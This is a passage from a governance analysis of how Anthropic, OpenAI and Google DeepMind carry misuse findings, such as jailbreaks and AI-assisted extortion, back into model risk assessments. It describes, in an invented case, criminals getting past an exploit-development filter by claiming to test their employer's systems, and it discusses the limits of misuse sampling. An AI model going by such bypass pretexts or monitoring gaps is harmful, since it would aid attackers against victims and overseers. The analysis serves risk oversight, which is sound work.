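The red team should repeat the critical step whenever the form implies that the model is more capable than the risk assessors assumed. It needs the same version of the model, the information the operators had, and an isolated copy of the target. The team should make one set of attempts with safeguards off, to measure what the model can do, and another with safeguards on, to see whether the operators' way around them still works.

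OpenAI's tests of its Astra model used a rule that would be good for these attempts. Experts could supervise the model for safety and check its results, but they couldn't give it knowledge or ideas. Without that rule, an expert may supply the skill that the operators lacked.

The target matters as much as the prompts. In one of these tests, Astra developed a working attack on a web browser after 29 hours, but the experts then discovered that their copy lacked some of the public version's security protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. The target in a case file may also have been poorly defended. A successful attack on a badly configured server is weak evidence that a model meets a threshold for well-defended targets, so the red team has to find out what defenses the operators faced.

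A model's memory of known flaws also complicates the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI believes that exposure to old vulnerabilities in training may have inflated the result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then succeeded with a different one it recalled. OpenAI therefore built another test from flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. A criminal benefits whether the model remembers an attack or works it out. But if the red team finds that the model only remembered it, the case is weaker evidence that the model could attack software with flaws nobody has described.

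If a tester can't reproduce a case, its confidence rating should fall, but the case should stay in the file. The operators may have spent weeks learning how to get good work out of the model, and a tester with two days may be worse at it.

Google DeepMind has used misuse records in a related way, to decide what to test. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, started from more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued. They drew up seven typical attack sequences, then used records of real breaches and experts' estimates to find the stages of each that took attackers the most time, effort or expertise. They chose 50 challenges to test those stages. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of them, including one of the 12 hard ones, and they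 concluded that AI mainly made attackers faster and let them work at larger scale.

That conclusion is about an old model, and current ones are far stronger. The method is still a good precedent because investigators' records determined what the testers measured. However, it pools thousands of attempts, so an average could easily hide one surprising case, which the seven-field form is meant to catch.

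OpenAI also included conversations from its technical investigations team when it measured how well Astra's misuse monitor flags dangerous activity. Those conversations provided evidence about a safeguard, but OpenAI relied on benchmarks and expert-led tests for the model's cyber capability rating.

### OpenAI's cyber tiers

The Frontier Governance Framework gives an assessor something definite to compare a case with. OpenAI describes three tiers of cyber capability:

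- **Tier 1:** the model's help is equivalent to publicly available resources, or it gives material technical help to active operations that use known methods.
- **Tier 2:** the model gives substantial uplift to small organisations by removing existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. It might automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities.
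- **Tier 3:** with tools, the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human intervention. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from only a high-level goal.

OpenAI's examples for Tier 1 include "coordinated campaigns affecting multiple organizations" and security advice that helps a campaign last longer. A campaign with fifty victims may therefore be a Tier 1 case. But if the gang behind it used the model only to translate ransom notes and tidy up scripts it already had, the number of victims measures the gang's activity rather than the model's capability.

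For Tier 2, the assessor has to find out what used to limit the number of attacks and whether the model removed that limit. Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish capability uplift, where more people can launch sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, where attacks become faster and more numerous. Throughput uplift can be relevant to Tier 2 as well as Tier 1, because Tier 2 is partly about scale.

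Suppose two criminals can each break into one company a month because every break-in takes weeks of skilled work. If an AI model does that work from start to finish against reasonably well-defended companies, it has removed the bottleneck, even though the criminals already knew how to do the work. If the model only helps them write emails faster and each break-in still takes them weeks, the bottleneck remains. The number of victims may be the same either way, for instance if the criminals target easier companies in the second case.

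Words such as "substantial" and "reasonably hardened" leave room for argument. Assessors would do well to write down how they interpret them before a case arrives, while no launch depends on the answer.

The same case can also matter for one model's rating and not for another's. The descriptions of Tiers 2 and 3 closely follow the High and Critical thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In February 2026, OpenAI deployed the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. It later assessed GPT-5.6 Sol at that level, and in September it declared Astra Critical. A misuse case showing Tier 2 capability in Astra would not change its rating, though it might reveal a weak safeguard. The same case in a smaller model that OpenAI had placed in Tier 1 would contradict that model's rating.

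### An invented case with forty accounts

A developer might place one of its cheaper models in Tier 1 and state in its risk assessment that "the model cannot find and exploit vulnerabilities for small groups that lack the skill to do so themselves."

Investigators confirm that 40 accounts took part in an extortion campaign. In 37 of them, the operators used the model for work they could already do, such as writing phishing emails, translating threats and sorting stolen files. In the other three, the model did work that the operators could not do themselves. It found a flaw in remote-access software that several companies used, wrote a working exploit and adapted it to each network.

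The investigator fills in the form for those three accounts. The operators had spent three weeks attacking the same companies with public hacking tools and failed, and they pasted in error messages that they evidently didn't understand. In the logs, they name the targets and the model does everything else. A filter on exploit development let the requests through because the operators claimed to be testing their own employer's systems. The red team repeats the step on an isolated copy of the software and succeeds in six attempts out of ten, without giving the model any hints. Two testers of similar skill, with public tools but no AI, fail in the same amount of time. Confidence is high that the model produced the exploit. Confidence is only moderate that the operators couldn't have succeeded without it, since they might have bought an exploit from someone else.

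Managers will probably ask how big the problem is. If detection catches a share *d* of such accounts, the estimated total is 40 divided by *d*, or about 80 if it catches half and 160 if it catches a quarter. The company may have little idea which is closer, and the difference affects how many investigators it needs and how much harm the campaign might do.

Whether 40 or 120 accounts went undetected, the capability evidence comes from the same three accounts. The undetected accounts might include more cases like these, or none. Scaling the three up to six or twelve would assume that such cases are detected at the same rate as accounts that wrote phishing emails, and there's no particular reason to believe that.

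The three accounts may not be three separate pieces of evidence. If one crew ran them all, the company has one case with three sets of logs. Three unconnected crews would be more persuasive, because the result would be harder to attribute to one unusually gifted operator. But if even one of the three accounts survives the red team's checks, the sentence in the assessment is false and someone has to rewrite it, which forty more accounts full of phishing emails would not have required.

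### Are three cases enough?

A sceptical assessor could object that cases like these are too few and too biased to move a threshold. Investigators tend to catch careless users, and they write up the cases with good logs and a dramatic story. Nobody can calculate a success rate from three such accounts, because nobody knows how many operators tried the same thing and gave up. Controlled tests avoid many of these problems and can be run before release. OpenAI rated Astra Critical before launch based on such tests, which was better than waiting for criminals to misuse the model.

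The objection holds for rates, because a biased search can make a rare event look common. But one well-documented case refutes a claim that something cannot be done, no matter how investigators found the case.

The reply is stronger because OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. It did this with Astra in August 2026, before it had finished its tests. It would therefore be inconsistent for OpenAI to leave a model at a lower level after a real user has done something with it that the level excludes.

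But the reply has limits. Most cases won't be documented well enough to show what the operators could have done without the model. Some thresholds also require more than one success. Tier 3 refers to "many" hardened systems, so a single break-in can't establish it. And if an assessment says something is unlikely, one case lowers confidence in that estimate without refuting it. It seems reasonable to let one well-documented case reopen an assessment and trigger new tests, but to let it overturn a conclusion only if the conclusion was that something couldn't happen.

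Test results also need interpretation, so an assessor who rejects field cases because they are messy still has to make judgments. Irregular, a security company that evaluated Astra for OpenAI, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, while OpenAI's own experts reported working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The two groups used different targets and set-ups.

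### When investigators find nothing

Assessors will often want to cite an absence of misuse findings as reassurance. The strength of that evidence depends on how many conversations reviewers read, how they chose them and how good they were at spotting misuse.

Suppose reviewers read 600 conversations, chosen at random from ten million, and find no dangerous ones. If the true share of dangerous conversations is *p*, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)^600. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.5%, which is the 95% upper bound. Dividing three by the sample size gives nearly the same answer. Since 0.5% of ten million is 50,000, the sample is compatible with anything from zero to about 50,000 dangerous conversations.

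That calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every dangerous conversation they read. If they recognise only half, the upper bound doubles to about 1%, or 100,000 conversations. A company can estimate the share that reviewers recognise by mixing known examples into the sample and counting how many they catch.

Reviewers are especially likely to miss a project that someone has split across sessions, accounts and products, a tactic that OpenAI includes in its threat model for Astra. Sampling whole accounts, or groups of linked accounts, would help, but each sample would take longer to read.

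Larger samples lower the upper bound slowly. To bring it down to 1,000 in ten million, perfect reviewers would have to read about 30,000 random conversations and find nothing, and to bring it down to 100, they would have to read about 300,000. This is why investigators usually search where they expect trouble, for example among conversations that a classifier has flagged. They find far more that way, but a clean result then applies only to the conversations they searched and gives no upper bound for the rest.

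The sample also has to come from conversations the company can read. OpenAI has Zero Data Retention commitments to protect customers' privacy, and traffic covered by them would presumably be missing from any later review. A developer should state when its bound covers only retained traffic.

Even a perfect search of every conversation would measure how people used a model rather than what it can do. A capable model might show no successful misuse because nobody with bad intentions has tried yet, or because filters stopped those who did. OpenAI makes a similar point in its Preparedness Framework, which calls past deployment an important source of information about existing risks but adds that new risks may need significant safeguards against harms that have never occurred.

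"We have seen no evidence of misuse" is too vague for a risk assessment. A usable version would be: "Reviewers read 600 randomly chosen conversations from June and found no dangerous ones. They catch about 80% of dangerous test examples, so up to about 62,000 of the month's ten million conversations could be dangerous."

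## Who reopens the risk assessment at Anthropic and OpenAI

An assessor may agree that a misuse finding contradicts a sentence in the risk assessment but lack the authority to reopen it. Anthropic and OpenAI have published clear rules about who approves an assessment, but their rules about who must revisit a finished one are less detailed. Most of these apply when the company does something new, such as releasing a more capable model, and few cover new ways that users employ a model already on sale.

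The case of the student with the copied jailbreak is a good test of these rules. It is relevant to the risk assessment, but nobody was in danger, so no police referral or press story will draw attention to it.

### How Anthropic approves a Risk Report

Anthropic sets out its procedure in version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026. The company's subject-matter experts assess the risks and draft the Risk Report. They ask colleagues to comment, especially on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and places that need more evidence, and usually consult trusted outsiders too. The draft and the comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who together make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans that depend on it. After approving the report, they send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit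 Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company.

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer comes closest to being responsible for the whole process. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework of this kind, and the first version included a commitment to appoint the officer. Under version 3.4 of the policy, the officer oversees how the company carries out the policy and whether it has enough resources to do so. The officer also approves decisions to develop or deploy models based on the risk assessments, reviews major contracts, proposes changes to the policy, handles reports of breaches and settles questions of interpretation.

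That list doesn't include receiving misuse findings, although Anthropic notes that the list is incomplete. An officer could almost certainly reopen an assessment because of the student's jailbreak, but wouldn't break any rule by never hearing about it.

The investigator who found the student could raise the case during the round of staff comments, if it is open. The investigator could also object to the passage on jailbreaks after the report is approved, when Anthropic shares the full text with at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version with all staff who have regular clearance. Until July 2026, the policy entitled all regular-clearance staff to the full text. Anthropic restricted access because some information that matters to the assessment is also highly sensitive. As a result, an investigator without access to the full text might never see the sentence that the case contradicts.

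Staff can also report possible breaches of the policy, anonymously if they wish. Anthropic promises to investigate these reports promptly, document what it finds and update the board every quarter. But leaving a misuse finding out of a Risk Report is not clearly a breach, so an employee who thinks the risk assessment is wrong may have to rely on persuading its drafters, with no promise of an investigation.

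### Where a misuse finding fits in the report

The student's case does fit naturally in a Risk Report. Anthropic counts threat intelligence among its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons, alongside red-teaming and bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws). It says all three are meant for "continually assessing the threat of jailbreaks". Each Risk Report must describe the safeguards on every model it covers and discuss how well they work. A drafter who knew about the student's jailbreak would have trouble justifying leaving it out of that discussion.

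The requirement to include evidence about capability is weaker. For each model, the drafters must report evaluations and, "as appropriate", other evidence they considered. A misuse case such as the extortion campaign, in which a model found and exploited a flaw for unskilled criminals, would count as other evidence. However, the drafters can only consider evidence they receive, and Anthropic doesn't require them to ask the investigators for any.

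Anthropic has a clause that comes very close to what is needed. In each Risk Report, it reviews its decisions since the last report to use certain new models internally, and asks whether those decisions still look reasonable "in light of any noteworthy new information". The same question applies to a public model after a misuse finding, but the review covers only internal deployments that no earlier report covered. If Anthropic extended the review to public models, the drafters would have to look for misuse findings every time they wrote a report.

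The student's case wouldn't trigger an extra analysis between reports either, because only a more capable release or a riskier internal model does. For an internal model, Anthropic must publish the analysis within 30 days of recognising the greater risk. Anthropic refined its approach to these analyses in May 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), but the July version of the policy still has no trigger for misuse.

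In an earlier version of the policy, from spring 2025, Anthropic committed to developing "internal safety procedures for incident scenarios" and listed this beside the Responsible Scaling Officer and the channel for reporting breaches. Version 3.4 keeps the officer and the channel, but its list of governance measures has no item on incidents. This omission doesn't show that Anthropic abandoned the procedures, which may well exist by now in another document.

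Repairs to the filters follow a much clearer path. In October 2024, Anthropic described plans for a rapid response to new jailbreaks. Once a classifier or a bug bounty revealed one, staff would patch it, or adjust the model's prompting if a patch wasn't ready. They would then retrain and test the classifiers, pass difficult cases to human reviewers and share intelligence with partners. Under such a system, the student's jailbreak might stop working within days, but the estimate of how often working jailbreaks appear would stay the same until someone thought to change it.

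### The seven-month wait

Each Risk Report has a coverage date, which may fall up to 30 days before publication. The report has to cover Anthropic's models and activities as they stood on that date. It may include later information, but Anthropic doesn't guarantee that such information is complete. Since Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months, the longest wait for a finding to appear in public is:

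30 days from coverage date to publication + 6 months to the next report ≈ 7 months

For example, suppose Anthropic publishes a report on 31 March with a coverage date of 1 March. Investigators confirm the student's jailbreak on 2 March, one day too late for guaranteed coverage. If Anthropic takes the full six months to publish the next report, it comes out on 30 September, 212 days after the finding. If Anthropic takes three months, it comes out on 30 June, 120 days after the finding.

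Most findings would wait less than this. If findings arrive evenly through the year and every coverage date falls 30 days before publication, the average wait is one month plus half the interval between reports, or about four months on the slower schedule and two and a half on the faster one.

The 30 days came with the coverage date, which Anthropic recently introduced in version 3.4 so that staff could write thorough reports without having to add very recent changes at short notice. This reason is sensible, and a month matters little if someone inside the company has already acted on the finding.

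The seven-month limit applies to public reporting, and Anthropic can act internally much sooner. Staff can repair a filter on the day they learn of a jailbreak, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can restrict a model without waiting for a report. When Anthropic updated the policy in April 2026, it clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this is appropriate.

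But the calculation also assumes that the drafters include the finding. If they never hear of it, or decide it isn't worth mentioning, there is no upper limit. The logs may be deleted before anyone can correct the mistake. Anthropic has at least studied part of this problem. By April 2026, it had completed an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards.

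A fixed deadline for considering misuse findings would make delays visible. In its review of the policy's first year, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one set of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The policy sets no such deadline for misuse findings, so a finding could go unread for three months and Anthropic would have no missed deadline to disclose.

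### Anthropic's compliance framework

The Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary. Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. Anthropic says the framework covers the risks of cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control over them. It sets capability tiers for judging models and describes how the company responds to safety incidents.

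Findings about cyberattacks match none of the thresholds in the Responsible Scaling Policy, but an assessor can compare the extortion case with a cyber tier in the compliance framework. In its explanation, though, Anthropic does not connect the tiers with the incident response or identify anyone who must check a tier after an incident.

*Silent Revision* (2026), a study of how developers alter their safety frameworks, reproduces the framework's changelog, which shows that Anthropic revises the tiers often. Anthropic changed them for all four categories on 2 March 2026, citing "evolving threat models and capability assessments". Misuse cases may have contributed to those threat models, but the entry gives no detail. Anthropic made further changes on 8 June and 24 July, and neither entry mentions a misuse case or an incident.

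The July change aligned the framework with version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which had taken effect 16 days earlier. Someone at Anthropic evidently has the job of updating the framework when the policy changes, and does it in about two weeks. A similar arrangement could carry misuse findings to the people who maintain the tiers. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether it worked. *Silent Revision* reports that the three earlier versions of the framework were missing from the site that hosts it, so readers can't see what the cyber tiers looked like before March.

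### OpenAI's two reports and its advisory group

OpenAI also has a voluntary framework and one for legal compliance. OpenAI (2026) describes the voluntary Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, while the Frontier Governance Framework applies the relevant parts of it to meet the law. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, divides the risk assessment into two reports.

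Before a release, OpenAI first compiles a Capabilities Report, which contains the results of automated tests and anything that affects how to interpret them. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company, reads the report and decides whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. If the evidence is unclear, the group can ask for a "deep dive", such as testing by human experts or a laboratory study.

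The Safeguards Report describes the ways someone could cause severe harm with the model, the safeguards against each, the evidence that those safeguards work, and the risk that remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence or call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI wants the group to keep any further demands as targeted and undisruptive as possible while still reducing the risk.

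At OpenAI, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can accept the remaining risk. This person also appoints the advisory group's members, who serve one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the final decision within the group. Leadership can decide without the group, which can advise but not block. The board can reverse a decision. OpenAI makes one person accountable for the outcome, while Anthropic gives the decision to two people and has no published rule for what happens if they disagree.

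OpenAI expects some evidence from real misuse to reach the advisory group before a release. Its examples of evidence for a Safeguards Report include how common jailbreaks were in earlier deployments, how quickly human reviewers detected and acted on violations, and how long it took to patch known jailbreaks. Much of this would have to come from investigators and enforcement records. But OpenAI calls the examples illustrative, so a report could rely on red-team tests instead.

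The timing of OpenAI's reviews creates the same difficulty as at Anthropic. The framework covers a new or updated deployment if it might plausibly reach a threshold and no existing Safeguards Report addresses the risks. It also covers a change in how OpenAI offers an existing model if the change makes the old reports "no longer reasonably applicable". The student's jailbreak meets neither condition, however much it undermines the old Safeguards Report, because it involves no new deployment and no change by OpenAI.

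The next review may still come soon. OpenAI's news page *Safety* lists an update on two GPT-6 models on 7 October 2026, safety documentation for another model on 26 October and a specialised cyber model on 5 November. If each of these led to a review, the group had three chances in a month to hear about recent jailbreaks. But those reviews would concern the new releases, so someone would still have to apply the lesson to the model the student used.

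### "Reasonable evidence" and the fast track

OpenAI makes one promise that clearly covers the student's jailbreak. If it finds "reasonable evidence that our safeguards are not working as expected", it will check the information and review whether they are sufficient. This is a more direct commitment to reopen part of an assessment than anything in Anthropic's policy, and it doesn't depend on a new release.

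OpenAI uses "we" throughout its promise and doesn't specify who decides whether evidence is reasonable, who carries out the review or how long it may take. The Safety Advisory Group seems the obvious candidate to take responsibility, because it judges whether safeguards are sufficient before a release. But the group meets to consider reports, so it can't review a jailbreak until someone writes it up and sends it.

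The promise also covers only safeguards. If the model in the extortion case had been a cheap one with no filter against writing exploits, every safeguard would have worked as expected, but the case would still show that OpenAI had underestimated the model. For evidence of that kind, OpenAI commits to reconsidering which categories of risk it tracks when it learns "significant new information", and to reassessing its tests as techniques for drawing out a model's abilities improve. Neither commitment would require anyone to revise an individual model's rating.

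When a risk of severe harm develops rapidly, OpenAI can ask the Safety Advisory Group to process a report urgently, and the group's chair should coordinate an immediate response with the company's leaders. OpenAI's example is a change in its understanding of model safety that requires an urgent response, and a misuse case could easily prompt such a change. However, OpenAI counts harm as severe only if it would kill or gravely injure people in the thousands, or cause economic losses of at least several hundred billion dollars. A jailbreak that defeats the biological filters might qualify, but if a student found it while passing the time, a staff member would have to argue that it exposed a risk on that scale. OpenAI doesn't specify who may request the urgent review.

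OpenAI can move quickly when the right people already have the evidence. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and internal tests from the previous few days, so nobody had to carry the results over from a misuse investigation.

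The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, had a dedicated Preparedness team monitor risks, watch for new ones, and report regularly to the Safety Advisory Group. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in a database of AI policies, describes both bodies and a process for identifying unknown risks. With regular reports, an investigator can put a case in the next one without having to persuade anyone that it is urgent.

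In version 2, the appendix on decision-making assigns duties to the advisory group, the company's leaders and a board committee, but none to a Preparedness team. The advisory group and the head of the safety organisation jointly oversee the framework. OpenAI also lowered the priority of safety drills in favour of continuous red-teaming. Red-teaming can show that a safeguard fails, but a drill could have shown whether the people who must act on the failure hear about it.

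### Triggers in the Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI makes a stronger promise in its Frontier Governance Framework, which is to update its report on a model when the basis for accepting the model's risks has been "materially undermined". Before the update, OpenAI must complete a new assessment of the model's systemic risks. The promise would cover a capability finding as well as a failed safeguard. But it applies only to models under the EU's AI Act, and again OpenAI doesn't name anyone to decide when the basis has been undermined. It assigns responsibility for compliance in Europe to a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, whose directors oversee systemic risks.

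Every six months, OpenAI also decides whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It will consider an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities "have not materially changed" since the last one. Read literally, this exception would let OpenAI leave the report unchanged at the six-month check after the extortion case, because the model could find and exploit the flaw all along, even though OpenAI would only just have learned of it. The rule on undermined acceptance should still apply, provided that someone invokes it.

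OpenAI may also run lighter tests when it has reason to think a model's risks have materially changed. After release, it uses threat intelligence, among other methods, to find out whether a model needs more safeguards. An investigator's finding could therefore lead to new tests, and those tests to an updated report. OpenAI lists these steps but doesn't say who carries a finding from one to the next.

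The framework does list who may propose changes to the framework itself: the Safety Advisory Group, the Head of Safety Systems, the Head of Preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and the executive leadership. OpenAI's lawyers oversee the process. The head of the investigators isn't on the list, though an investigator could presumably ask someone who is for help. But changing the framework alters the rules for all models, and a misuse finding usually calls for reassessing only one.

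### Which version applies in December 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In version 2, the company had said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It had not done so by 1 September, when it declared Astra Critical and still linked to the framework of April 2025.

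At the end of September, OpenAI was "working on a framework" for the safety documents it wants before large training runs. That framework may or may not be part of the rewrite. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework was probably still in force in early December 2026, though the evidence is indirect: OpenAI's safety news page lists no new version between 7 October and 9 November. The company's practice may have changed before the text did, since it published new rules on incidents in November.

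### The dispute over the Preparedness team

The people have changed more visibly than the document. In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) describes the job as leading the technical strategy and execution of the Preparedness Framework, and includes misuse among the risks to monitor. Whoever held the job would have been the natural contact for an investigator. OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic for the job in February 2026.

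In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated this and added that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with different people responsible for biological risk and cyber risk. Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI but moved to studying the implications of AI that improves itself. The OECD's entry on the change, cited earlier, also describes the team as dissolved.

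OpenAI denies this. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web on 18 August. The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical capabilities, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Next Web added the denial to its article and admitted it should have asked for comment before publishing, but noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

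In both accounts, different people lead the work on different risks, but the accounts differ on whether those people still form a team. For a misuse finding, it matters more whether an investigator has one person to send it to or has to choose among three.

The Next Web gives arguments for both arrangements. With a single team, someone sees all the risks together, and outsiders can identify who made a decision. But warnings sent to a central team can be filed and forgotten, and specialists who sit near the engineers may understand a finding faster. The specialist arrangement may well work better for a case that plainly belongs to one subject, such as the student's biological jailbreak.

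Dividing responsibility by subject is riskier for cases that cross subjects. If OpenAI had a case like Anthropic's stolen access key, the cyber leader would have no particular reason to look for a link to biological weapons, and the biology leader might never see the case. Jain, the head of safety, is the first person responsible for both subjects, so noticing the link may depend on how much detail reaches Jain.

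The legal framework from May 2026 still included a Head of Preparedness. Neither OpenAI's statement nor The Next Web's article names a successor to Scandinaro, so it is unclear whether anyone holds that title. Jain is now the person most likely to be responsible for passing findings from investigators to risk assessors, but OpenAI has not described that as part of the job.

### The seven steps at both companies

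The table below applies the seven steps to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, OpenAI's two frameworks, and OpenAI's August statement about who leads the work. "Named" means the company has publicly assigned the step to a particular person or role. "Implied" means the step seems to follow from someone's other duties. Teams clearly do much of this work at both companies, but a team's involvement doesn't make any one person answerable for it.

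| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect | Implied: the threat intelligence team | Implied: the monitoring and investigation teams |
| 2. Investigate | Implied: the threat intelligence team | Implied: the response teams in the incident plan |
| 3. Escalate | None | None |
| 4. Translate into evidence | Implied: the experts who draft the Risk Report | Implied: the research leader for the subject |
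| 5. Reopen the assessment | Implied: the Responsible Scaling Officer | Implied: the Safety Advisory Group, with its chair in urgent cases |
| 6. Decide | Named: the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, jointly | Named: the chief executive or a delegate |
| 7. Record and report | Named for a finished Risk Report: the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. None for a finding that changes nothing | None: OpenAI promises to document the advisory group's decisions but names nobody to do it |

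## Who reopens the risk assessment at Google DeepMind and other developers

Outsiders can at least identify who makes the final decision at Anthropic and OpenAI, but Google publishes no name or job title for any of the seven steps. Google does allow evidence from real use to change a finished assessment.

### When Google updates an assessment

Google DeepMind's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026) sets two kinds of capability threshold. A Critical Capability Level marks the point at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A Tracked Capability Level does the same for significant but not severe harm. If a model reaches either level, staff assess the residual risk. At a critical level, they also write a safety case, an argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

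After release, Google may update the risk assessment, safety case or safeguards based on what it learns from monitoring, including information about incidents. "The appropriate governance function" reviews material updates to a safety case. A misuse finding can therefore lead Google to update the risk assessment, but Google doesn't commit to doing so, set a deadline or assign anyone to start an update.

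This rule fits the student's jailbreak well if the model has reached one of the levels for biological weapons. Google counts finding and patching jailbreaks among its safeguards, and its assessors can consider how likely someone is to get around those safeguards. An assessor who heard about the jailbreak would know which part of the assessment to correct.

It is harder to say whether the extortion case would reopen the risk assessment. Google has a critical level for cyberattacks but no tracked level, so a model below the critical level needs no residual risk assessment or safety case. Google accepts such a model because it "should not possess the capabilities" to contribute substantially to a severe attack. The three accounts in which the model did the criminals' work would be evidence against that judgement. But Google says it repeats a capability assessment when a new version has materially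 greater abilities, and this model hasn't changed. Staff could still test it again, since Google DeepMind says it manages risk before and after deployment "as appropriate".

The case would also be less decisive under the wording of Google's cyber level. OpenAI's tiers describe what a model can do, which one good case can prove. Google's level requires the model to help with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The assessor would have to estimate how much harm the model adds across all attackers, and three accounts are little evidence of that.

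Google uses two baselines. It defines its misuse thresholds by comparison with a world without generative AI. When it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may also consider what other companies' public models can do and how well their safeguards work. So if an investigator writes in the form's "without the model" field that the criminals could have used another chatbot, that note could help justify keeping the model on sale.

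Assessors may also consider how often people have tried to misuse models at the same level, calling for stronger safeguards if attempts are common and possibly accepting weaker ones if they are rare. Investigators' records can influence this decision, so if investigators missed most attempts or never passed them on, assessors could wrongly conclude that attempts are rare.

Google relies most directly on evidence of how a model has been used when Google itself is the user. One of its critical levels applies once a model "has been used to accelerate AI development" well beyond historical rates. Google can observe that internally, but for misuse it depends on investigators finding outside users who are trying to hide.

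### Who decides at Google

Google DeepMind covers governance in three sentences. It calls its internal structure comprehensive, says responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization", and mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with escalation procedures.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of GovAI, calls this section thin. The author objects that readers can't tell from it who makes which decisions, whether anyone can stop a release, how staff escalate a concern, or how Google settles disagreements between teams. Google may well cover all of this in internal documents. But leaving out how it settles disagreements is a serious omission, because an investigator's finding is most likely to get stuck when teams disagree about what it means.

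The same author thinks version 3.1 improves the framework overall and tentatively welcomes Google's choice not to write a separate framework for legal compliance. That choice should also help with misuse findings, because Google should have only one set of judgements to correct after a single case, while Anthropic and OpenAI may have to correct two.

Google's *Progress Report* (2026), a February review of its work on responsible AI, identifies two governance bodies. One of them, Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum, reviews new models and approves their release. It is probably the "governance function" in the framework, or part of it, though Google doesn't say so. The forum's published job is to review launches, and a misuse finding about an existing model doesn't involve one.

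Applications that use the models go through separate reviews. If investigators find a jailbreak in the Gemini app, the app's staff might add a filter there and consider the problem solved, while customers can still use the jailbreak on the same model through other products. Someone has to recognise that the finding applies to the model as well as the app.

The other body is the AGI Futures Council, which brings together senior Google managers and board members of Alphabet, Google's parent company. It advises the board and management on the long-term opportunities and risks of artificial general intelligence, including priorities for technical safety and security. It might discuss a trend across hundreds of misuse cases, but almost certainly not a single jailbreak. Google says the council offers perspectives and recommendations, and doesn't describe it as approving or reopening assessments.

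Google DeepMind promises to review its framework as a whole at least once a year, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy has been "materially undermined". Its examples of what the review will draw on include research, evaluation results and information from industry forums. Misuse findings aren't among the examples, although they could reach the review through one of those channels.

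### Google's investigators

The Google Threat Intelligence Group, which is outside Google DeepMind, tracks state-backed hackers, criminals and influence campaigns, including people who misuse Gemini. It publishes its reports through Google Cloud. Reports in its series on AI appeared in February, May, September and November 2026.

The group has sources that many developers lack. For its May report, it combined evidence from Gemini, its own research and the work of Mandiant, the Google business that helps organisations respond to break-ins. Mandiant's staff may be able to tell from a victim's network whether a piece of code worked, which is often unclear from chat logs.

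The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes how findings about state-backed hackers reached the model developers. The hackers had used Gemini to research targets, write code and fix malware. Google disabled their accounts and other assets, and Google DeepMind used the findings to strengthen its classifiers and the model so that Gemini would refuse similar requests. The group produced the report with Google DeepMind, according to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*.

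One case in that report would be useful to an assessor because it shows safeguards working. A group based in China used Gemini several days a week to fix code and develop tools for break-ins. The group's activity triggered safety systems, and Gemini did not comply with its attempts to create capabilities that Google's policies forbid. If a developer passed on only its failures, its assessors would underestimate its safeguards.

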